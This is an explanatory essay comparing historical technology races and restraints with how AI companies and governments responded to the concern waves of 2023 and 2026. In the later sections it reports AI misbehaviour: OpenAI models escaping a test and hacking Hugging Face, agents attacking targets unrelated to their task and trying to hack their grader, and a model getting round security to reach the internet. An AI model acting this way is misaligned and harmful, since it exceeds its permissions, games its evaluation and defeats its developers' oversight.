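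After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, several leading Manhattan Project physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, opposed building a hydrogen bomb because they feared the weapon itself. Other officials feared that the Soviet Union would build one first, and Truman sided with them in January 1950.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, Daniel Ellsberg worked at RAND, a research organisation that advised the American air force. He had written an essay against nuclear weapons as a schoolboy, and he was now so sure a nuclear war was coming that he didn't join the pension plan. According to secret estimates, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred long-range missiles by 1961 and could then destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg and his colleagues concluded that the United States could best prevent the war by quickly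 building up its forces.

In 1961, a new estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, while the United States had about forty. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but he had decided in 1958 not to build many. The United States continued its build-up even after the new estimate. Belfield thinks the earlier overestimate of Soviet missiles may have led to the large missile forces being built about five years sooner.

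A reader of the essay objected that the physicists were right to guard against a Nazi monopoly on the bomb, because it would have been terrible and their worst fears could have been right. Belfield largely agreed about the early decisions. In both 1944 and 1961, however, the Americans learned that their rival was behind and kept going, which is harder to defend.

### Soviet biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and had destroyed its stockpile by 1972. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, a few months after its leaders approved a huge expansion of their own programme. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) estimates that the programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, some designed to make thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of being ordered to. A British draft of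 the treaty had included inspections, but the two superpowers removed them.

Soviet officials distrusted the American renunciation. The security police told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing germ weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. From late 1969 until mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army had used a double agent to send Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists summary of a 2012 book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, says the reports "may have reinforced" what the Soviets already believed. Leitenberg, who had interviewed former officials and scientists, later concluded that the reports did not affect the Soviet decision.

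The Soviet biologists feared instead that Western science was leaving them behind. According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, the chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted the leadership to fund genetic engineering. He reportedly said that nobody would support ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." He argued that the Americans would probably use the new methods to create deadlier germs. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of biological weapons, needed such an argument too, because some of his colleagues considered his programme useless.

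Fear of the United States was therefore partly a way to win support for the programme. It worked only because Soviet leaders found the threat believable, and they had no inspectors to prove it wrong. This account relies heavily on scientists who were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions, and the official records remain secret. Fear of a rival also cannot explain why the programme started in 1928, since by Leitenberg's account no other country had one then.

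### Al-Qaeda's anthrax

On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to al-Qaeda's military chief about biological and chemical weapons. He said that al-Qaeda became aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" about how easily people could make them. The message is unusually direct evidence of an attention hazard. A journalist later found it on a computer he bought in Kabul.

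The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* suggests one warning he may have had in mind. In November 1997, US defence secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

The message also lists things to read, including *Peace or Pestilence*, which Theodor Rosebury, a scientist from the wartime American programme, published in 1949 to warn people about germ warfare. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet programme had also learned from two of Rosebury's books, which suggests that a warning with enough technical detail can help a weapons programme.

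Other evidence suggests the warnings mattered less. Former CIA director George Tenet thought al-Qaeda became interested after a Japanese cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Harmouch (2026) describes al-Qaeda's longstanding ambition to acquire weapons of mass destruction, which bin Laden considered a religious duty. The group had a committee for such weapons in the early 1990s, before Cohen's broadcast. The warnings may have drawn al-Zawahiri's attention to germs without giving him the wish to kill on a mass scale.

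The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist failed to obtain a deadly strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had to abandon the laboratory in Kandahar when American-led forces invaded in 2001. According to Deccan Herald, the former CIA officer Rolf Mowatt-Larssen thinks al-Qaeda got further, and had both a laboratory and a deadly strain by September 2001 but had not turned the strain into a weapon. CTC Sentinel (2026) concludes that terrorists after 2001 only experimented with crude weapons that killed few people. Cohen's warning may have interested al-Qaeda in anthrax, but hearing it couldn't have given the group the skill to make it. The warning also alerted the people responsible for preventing an attack, and nobody has measured how much that helped.

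### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

One of these races was about AI itself. In 1982, Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year programme to build "Fifth Generation" computers, which would reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. American computer scientists warned that Japan could dominate computing as it had begun to dominate cars and electronics. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck made this argument in their popular 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*.

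That year, the American military agency DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. DARPA promised a vehicle that could drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage battles. The Japanese challenge helped to sell the plan to Congress, though DARPA also had military reasons for wanting it. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility objected that nobody should trust such software in a war, but the objection had little effect on the budget.

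The episode shows that American officials would spend heavily on AI because a rival seemed ahead. It can't show the effect of fearing that machines might escape human control, because hardly anyone on either side thought they might. Japan's programme ended in the early 1990s with few products that anyone wanted to buy. DARPA had already cut back its AI work because the technology was disappointing and the money was needed elsewhere.

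### Biologists who stopped

In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that a laboratory might accidentally create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from tumour viruses. Several of them had invented the methods used in these experiments.

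As far as anyone knows, scientists complied with the pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments. About 140 of them met at Asilomar in February 1975 and replaced it with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments. The American government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than people had feared. The pause lasted about seven months and the first company based on the technique started in 1976, so the restraint did little to slow the field. Restraint was also easier because relatively few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public grants, and their own staff would probably be the first infected by anything that escaped.

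The Soviet Union was taking up genetic engineering at the same time as Berg's group. Berg's group feared what a modified microbe might do, while Soviet leaders had heard that the Americans would use such microbes as weapons. The comparison is close to a natural experiment because the technology was the same and the fears differed, but it cannot isolate the effect of fear because the Soviet programme was also military and secret.

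Some biologists have recently tried to stop much earlier. Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A "mirror" bacterium would use the opposite forms, and the defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such a bacterium could cause deadly infections across many species, and argued that nobody should make one unless strong evidence showed it was safe. Kate Adamala, one of the 38, had already given up her own work towards a mirror cell.

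Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss what to do. Since then, the debate has mostly been about where research should stop, because mirror-image molecules could make long-lasting medicines, and chemists do not want to lose useful work that falls well short of creating a living cell. The warning's authors had expected a mirror bacterium to be at least a decade away, so scientists have given up very little so far by not pursuing one, and few people have been able to defy the warning. The authors also took the same risk as Cohen by publicly describing a terrible weapon.

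### Nuclear power

Ordinary people played a larger part in slowing nuclear power. Local opponents helped stop a plant planned for Bodega Bay, California, in 1964. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants after the Fukushima accident. These dates come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, which estimates that countries turning away from nuclear power lost billions of dollars and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Many of those deaths were caused by air pollution from coal plants that kept running.

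AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), by Rick Korzekwa, explains why the opposition had such a lasting effect. Safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build. Companies then built fewer and lost the chance to learn to build them more cheaply, so the plants stayed expensive. Regulators also had little reason to be flexible, because the public would blame them for an accident but not thank them for a plant that ran safely.

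Fear of a technology can therefore hold it back for decades, even when it is worth a lot of money. Korzekwa's main doubt is who would have received that money, since much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which an electricity company can't sell. A country that gives up nuclear power may also pay more for electricity, but this doesn't give its neighbours the power to conquer it.

### Which fear made the difference?

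The answers below describe what people believed at the time, even where they were wrong.

| Case | Was a rival thought to be ahead? | Would winning exclude others? | Would the maker be harmed? | Could anyone check compliance? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb, 1939–45 | Yes, until 1944 | Yes, for a time | Unlikely at first | No | Sped up |
| American missiles, 1957–61 | Yes | Possibly, by a first strike | Only in a war | Not until spy satellites | Sped up |
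| Soviet germ weapons, 1971 | Yes | No | By accident | No | Sped up |
| Al-Qaeda's anthrax, 1999 | Not a race | No | By accident | No | Tried and failed |
| American military AI, 1983 | Yes | Partly, in business | No | No limits to check | Spending rose |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | No | No | Yes, laboratory staff first | Mostly | Brief pause, then rules |
| Nuclear power, from 1964 | No | No | Yes, people nearby | Yes | Slowed in some countries |
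| Mirror life, from 2024 | No | No | Yes | Partly | Some researchers stopped |

Fear of a rival predicts these outcomes better than fear of the technology. People put in more effort in all four cases where they thought a rival was ahead, while at least some people held back in the three civilian cases with no such rival. People in both groups feared the technology. Szilárd and Ellsberg dreaded nuclear war as much as Berg dreaded a new microbe, yet both worked to strengthen America's nuclear forces.

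A rival's lead does not always cause a race. Khrushchev knew he was behind in missiles and for several years chose not to catch up. President Nixon gave up germ weapons during the Cold War with no way to check that the Soviet Union would do the same, partly because American officials saw little military use for them. Each leader seems to have decided he could accept his rival having more of the weapon.

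Sometimes people already wanted to build and then found a rival to justify it. Ovchinnikov wanted modern laboratories before he warned about American germ weapons. John F. Kennedy attacked his opponents over the missile gap, and Belfield notes that it is still unclear whether Kennedy believed in it. If officials exaggerate a rival's lead to get money they already want, the fear will appear just before the spending without being its main cause.

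The other columns contain competing explanations. In the cases of restraint, the decision-makers, or people they answered to, would have been among the first victims of an accident. Checking compliance was usually easier too. A nuclear power plant is easy to see, but a germ weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory, and a data centre training a dangerous AI may look much like one updating a search engine from the outside. This is one reason governments now try to control the chips instead.

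It also mattered whether the people who were afraid controlled the work. The biologists who signed Berg's letter ran the laboratories, so they could stop the experiments themselves. The nuclear physicists had similar power in 1939, when they could still decide what to publish. By 1945 the army and the president were in charge, and the physicists could only resign or send petitions.

### How far the cases can be trusted

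Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations. Even if every answer in the table were a plain yes or no, four conditions could combine in sixteen ways, most of which never occur here. The type of project alone could also explain the pattern, since all the projects that sped up or tried to were military or terrorist, and all the ones that people restrained were civilian.

People also remember these cases because of how they turned out, and nobody writes histories of the many warnings that produced neither a weapon nor a ban. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects only examples in which concern for others overcame an incentive to build, and Belfield chose two races that rested on a mistake. A reader pointed out that Belfield's essay gave much less space to errors in the other direction, such as the American belief that the Soviet Union needed a decade to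 build an atomic bomb, when it took four years. Belfield replied that he meant the essay as a cautionary tale and did not claim to show which error was more common.

The choice of comparison can settle the answer in advance. People will expect a race if they start from the Manhattan Project and a pause if they start from Asilomar. Hatz (2025) notes in a review of nuclear analogies that people have compared AI to nuclear fission, climate change, the invention of fire and first contact with aliens.

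Even the kind of restraint that worked for earlier technologies might not be enough for AI. Italy gave up nuclear power while France kept building, and Italians were still safer from accidents at home. Korzekwa points out that the danger from reactors grows roughly with their number, so partial restraint removes part of the risk. If a single advanced AI could endanger the whole world, a ban like Italy's would protect nobody, because other countries could still build one.

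## Has growing concern changed how fast AI companies move?

Concern about advanced AI has surged twice since ChatGPT came out, first in the spring of 2023 and again from the summer of 2026. If warnings slow AI companies down or speed them up, what the companies did after each surge should show some sign of it. Neither surge is a clean test, because each came shortly after an event that changed people's minds about AI. The first followed ChatGPT's release, and the second followed a hacking incident involving OpenAI's models.

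### The appeals of 2023

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not quickly agree. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories when the letter came out, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

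All three did sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk, published on 30 May. It contained no specific demands, so a chief executive could sign it and keep training bigger models.

No leading company announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Mostaque's own company released a language model in April, though it was far too small for the letter to cover. OpenAI came closest to the pause proposed in the letter. Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also complained that the letter lacked technical detail. OpenAI had already spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, so a gap between models was probably normal for the company.

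In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still holds that the idea of a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This argument is reasonable for laboratory research, but it matters less for laws and treaties, which take years to prepare and don't depend on having a clever model to study.

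### What happened after the 2023 letter

| | Before the letter | After the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Models | ChatGPT (November 2022), GPT-4 and the first public Claude (March 2023) | Claude 2 and Llama 2 (July 2023), Grok (November), Gemini (December) |
| Investment | Microsoft's reported $10 billion for OpenAI (January 2023) | Up to $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google for Anthropic (September and October) |
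| New companies | Inflection (2022), Moonshot and xAI (March 2023) | Mistral (April), DeepSeek (July), Safe Superintelligence (2024) |

Companies did not stop, and private investment in generative AI was almost eight times as high in 2023 as in 2022, according to Stanford University's AI Index. But the rush began before the letter. Google's managers declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022, and Microsoft made its huge investment the following month. The founders of Mistral and DeepSeek showed little sign of fearing extinction, so concern is a poor explanation for why they joined. Of the companies that started after the letter, only Safe Superintelligence fits the theory that worried people create competitors.

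The trend in computing power is similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks it, estimated in 2024 that the amount used to train the most capable models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling roughly every six months. If every company had paused for six months, as the letter asked, the largest training runs of 2024 would have used about half as much computing power. The trend shows no such dip. A delay of a few weeks could easily go unnoticed, however, because companies train only a handful of the largest models each year.

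The 2023 appeals therefore did not visibly speed companies up or slow them down. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with another letter, this one against building superintelligence. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, but it did not stop any company either.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. They also hacked four services that OpenAI did not name, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Amodei, AI agents in a swarm attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He thought a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

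On 28 July, about a week after the news broke, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The employees wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They also said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone down together.

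The first published version had 1,171 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison gives the total as 1,324 a few days later. Among the signatories, according to Fortune (2026), were Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from the first evening:

| Company | Signatures | Employees listed on LinkedIn | Share |
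|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees had not signed. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers focused on senior people, and that much more than 4% of the biggest names signed. A substantial number of signatories also came from Meta, but he found Musk's AI company, by then part of SpaceX, conspicuously absent.

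In 2023, mostly outsiders had asked the companies to stop immediately, but now insiders were asking the government to prepare a way of slowing down in case it became necessary. This was much easier to agree to, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz thinks the letter's main strength is that people could sign it without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act.

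Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too soft. It opens with the claim that a dramatically better future is possible but "not guaranteed". He compared this to engineers promising better commutes over a bridge that experts gave between a 2% and a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, when any such bridge would close immediately. He also doubted that the "security measures" the letter mentions could restrain a superintelligence. Mowshowitz found some of this too harsh, but agreed that the letter understated the danger.

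### From the letter to the second essay

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Employees publish their letter |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks |
| By 9 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| About 12 September | Amodei publishes his first essay on pacing |
| 8 October | Yoshua Bengio urges safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies |
| 12 November | Nonprofits sue to halt development of the most advanced AI |
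| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Amodei publishes his second essay, and Altman and Brockman publish theirs |

Coxon, a researcher, said that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers and users intend), publicly replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan.

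Amodei's first essay came out within days of Coxon's resignation, but he gave two other reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he thought every company should treat as if its own models had carried it out.

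He proposed three steps. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access an employee has, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. The second needs the government's help, partly because competition law may forbid companies from agreeing to slow down, just as it forbids cartels from agreeing to produce less.

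Bengio, who had long since stopped playing down the danger, gave his advice in the title of an October essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Amodei is betting instead that careful people do more good inside a careful company, but one of his arguments suggests that resignations might work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice soon afterward. If companies adopt safety practices to attract recruits, they may also do so to keep their staff.

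The lawsuit of 12 November names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. According to Claims Journal, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed it in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Executives could once give such warnings without consequence, but the warnings may now be used as evidence against them. That could make executives more careful about what they build, or only about what they say. Anthropic announced its delay less than three weeks later, too soon for a court to have forced it.

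### What Anthropic changed

In his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would delay it further if necessary. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run a copy of it.

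Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. A commenter who had read the essay closely added that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

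Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the delay, so it is better evidence for the effect of concern than OpenAI's pause, which followed a break-in. But the Hugging Face attack was one of his two stated reasons for wanting a slower pace, so concern was not the only cause of this delay either.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and needed the computers for later stages of training anyway. This is plausible because Anthropic had introduced two new models that month. Another noted that the six weeks would end at about the time a new Congress took office. A third replied that faking such a public promise would be so outrageous that someone would probably blow the whistle. The outside evaluators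 Anthropic now lets in could also check whether the pause is real.

The delay did have a downside for Anthropic. The company had just sold $81 billion of shares in the largest stock market debut on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), and its new shareholders presumably did not want its products to arrive later. But a company with that much new money can absorb a six-week delay more easily than most.

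### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, considers the delay less substantial. Its model's median estimate of the delay in dangerous capabilities is two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

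Both can be right because they measure different things. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay halves its lead. But during those six weeks, Anthropic's researchers could keep looking for better algorithms and improving existing models, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever they discover.

A 42-day delay to a model can set research back by only about three days. Suppose the delayed model would have made Anthropic's researchers 6% faster. Working without it for 42 days would then lose them 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of progress. The 6% is made up for illustration, and the group's actual calculation is far more complicated. If a new model made researchers twice as fast, the same delay would set them back the full 42 days, so such delays should matter more as AI does more of the research.

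Amodei wants the law to make every company wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland's group expects more from these waiting periods.

| Measure | Median delay to fully automated AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continues throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
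| A 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improvement | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are very uncertain. They differ because a delay to one training run happens once, while a waiting period recurs with each new model and slows the process by which each model helps build the next. Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei would impose on everyone, which suggests how much restraint he thinks a company can manage alone.

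The six-week delay therefore hurts Anthropic a lot and gains the world very little time. It isn't worthwhile if extra time is the only benefit, but the forecast covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its weights from theft, it may prevent a rival from catching up overnight. It could also use the time to align its model better, which would make the model safer whenever it arrives.

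### What the other companies did

OpenAI slowed down first. On 18 August it said it had stopped some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model improves by trial and error, were still on hold, while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. According to Lotz, OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round the company's security and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

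Any company would worry about an attack by its own software, even if it had never heard of extinction risk. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives another reason for the slowdown. Early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI first published that framework in December 2023, a few months after Anthropic's scaling policy and the British summit. Some of the concern of 2023 may therefore have slowed OpenAI almost three years later, when a model approached a limit the company had set for itself. A study of only the six months after the pause letter would miss this possible effect.

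Altman's statements went further than his company's actions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that, the day after the employees' letter came out, he said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. In September he told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). OpenAI still released Astra that autumn and an improved version in November.

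On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed a limit on how much more capable than people a superintelligence may become, which could rise as safety measures improved. They also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) remarked, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The criticism is fair, but OpenAI can support a limit on superintelligence while also pursuing faster progress up to that limit. The proposal restrains OpenAI only once its models come near the limit, wherever that turns out to be.

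Google and Meta are harder to judge. Senior people at both signed the employees' letter, including Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Meta's director of alignment and risk. A DeepMind researcher who signed it listed Demis Hassabis among the leaders who had publicly supported being able to slow down. But OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that Mowshowitz names as endorsing the letter, and the only ones that Lotz reports as having delayed training. Both Google and Meta later joined the voluntary White House accord on AI.

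Zhipu AI had made a comparable promise before the second wave. It was the only Chinese company among the 16 that agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish limits on the risks they would accept. The American employees' letter was addressed to Washington, and its leading signatories all worked for companies outside China. Chinese developers therefore had little reason to treat the letter as their own commitment, and might reasonably have read it as advice to their competitors.

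The 2026 wave of concern, unlike that of 2023, changed what some companies did. The two that slowed, OpenAI and Anthropic, are the two whose founders talked most about the danger from the beginning. This may mean that worried founders slow down sooner. It may also mean that the companies furthest ahead encounter dangerous behaviour first, and that Google or Meta would slow down too after a similar scare. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that staying in charge of civilisation would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

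### Slowing down while staying ahead

In one paragraph of his second essay, Amodei argues both for slowing down and for winning the race. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the next sentence, he says the industry must slow down enough to get safely through this "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

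He argues against stopping because authoritarian governments might take the lead, people would lose the benefits of AI, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He has long made the argument about authoritarian governments. In the same week as the employees' letter, he warned that they might build models more powerful than America's, and called for a crackdown on companies that train models on the outputs of American ones. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment".

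The two positions are compatible if the United States can use its lead to slow down. A country that is a year ahead can slow down by several months and still finish first, and restricting sales of advanced chips to China would lengthen the lead and allow a longer slowdown. Amodei can therefore ask for both safety talks with China and strict export controls in the same plan.

By his own figures, the United States can slow down only a little before it loses its lead over China. In September he wrote that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. In November he put the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Even giving up the whole lead would provide only the lower end of the extra time he wants. The rest would have to come from stricter export controls or from an agreement under which China slows down too.

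Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and he does not believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligence. The United States can't slow down for that long on its own without losing its lead. He would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

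Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts Amodei's point that America has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but he objects to Anthropic's part in the race. Amodei admits that the race to the top works best when the careful company leads, and that its lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safer practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. Amodei also says that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is not leading, so Mowshowitz has an obvious alternative in which Anthropic sets the same example from second place.

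A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defended Amodei by treating the decision as a bet. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance by 20 percentage points. This difference is the saviour premium from Tan's model, and it depends on Anthropic's rivals carrying on. If a pause made an agreement with China more likely, as Lifland hopes, stopping could be the better bet. If an agreement would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, then with the commenter's figures, stopping is better whenever it has more than a 57% chance of producing an agreement.

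If negotiations collapsed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless of what anyone else did, Lifland would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei recommends something close to that now. They mainly disagree about whether to stop development and try to negotiate with China first.

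## Has growing concern made governments race or restrain?

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter asked the US government for something no company could do alone. A government can restrain its own AI developers, speed them up, or hinder a rival country's, and it can do any of these without being worried about AI itself. A country that stops selling chips to a rival may fear AI that nobody can control, or it may fear only the rival's army. The reasons officials give are the best evidence of which fear motivated them, although officials also choose reasons that will please their audience.

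### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain held the first government summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. This warning did not name any country as a threat. The declaration created no obligations, but Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models.

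Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed the executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. A year later, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* combined safety with competition. Its full title lists advancing American leadership first, then using AI for national security, and then fostering AI safety.

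President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, at the next big summit, in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". China, France and the European Union signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. Britain objected partly because it thought the declaration didn't deal enough with national security. Within days, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

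At the summit in India a year after that, the American delegation openly promoted "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Warnings about AI risk had continued between Bletchley and Delhi, but the United States had a new administration, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap model that came close to the best American ones.

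### "Situational Awareness"

The best-known attempt to turn concern about AI into a case for national competition is Leopold Aschenbrenner's long essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on the team that was trying to find ways to control superintelligence, and he wrote that the problem was still unsolved. His argument runs roughly as follows:

- AGI is plausible by 2027, and millions of copies of it could then automate AI research and produce superintelligence soon afterwards.
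- Whoever has superintelligence first may gain an overwhelming military advantage.
- American laboratories guard their secrets so badly that China could steal the key ones, so the government will have to take charge.
- The safest path is a large American lead, which the United States can spend on safety when the most dangerous moment comes.

Aschenbrenner treated fear of advanced AI as a reason to build it faster. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", and argued that once ahead, the United States could also negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

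*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) raises several objections to Aschenbrenner's argument. China might attack before the United States built superintelligence. If it didn't, Washington would still have to intimidate Beijing into accepting its rules or overthrow its government without unbearable losses, and Aschenbrenner did not make clear how. He feared that superintelligence would let a dictatorship last forever, but an American monopoly could also produce an American dictator. He also assumed that the United States would care enough about safety to use its lead to work on it.

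Events have since tested that last assumption. On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to give up some speed for safety. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that when Trump was asked about this the next day, he said the United States was leading China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." A lead gives a country room to slow down, but its leader may not want to risk losing that lead.

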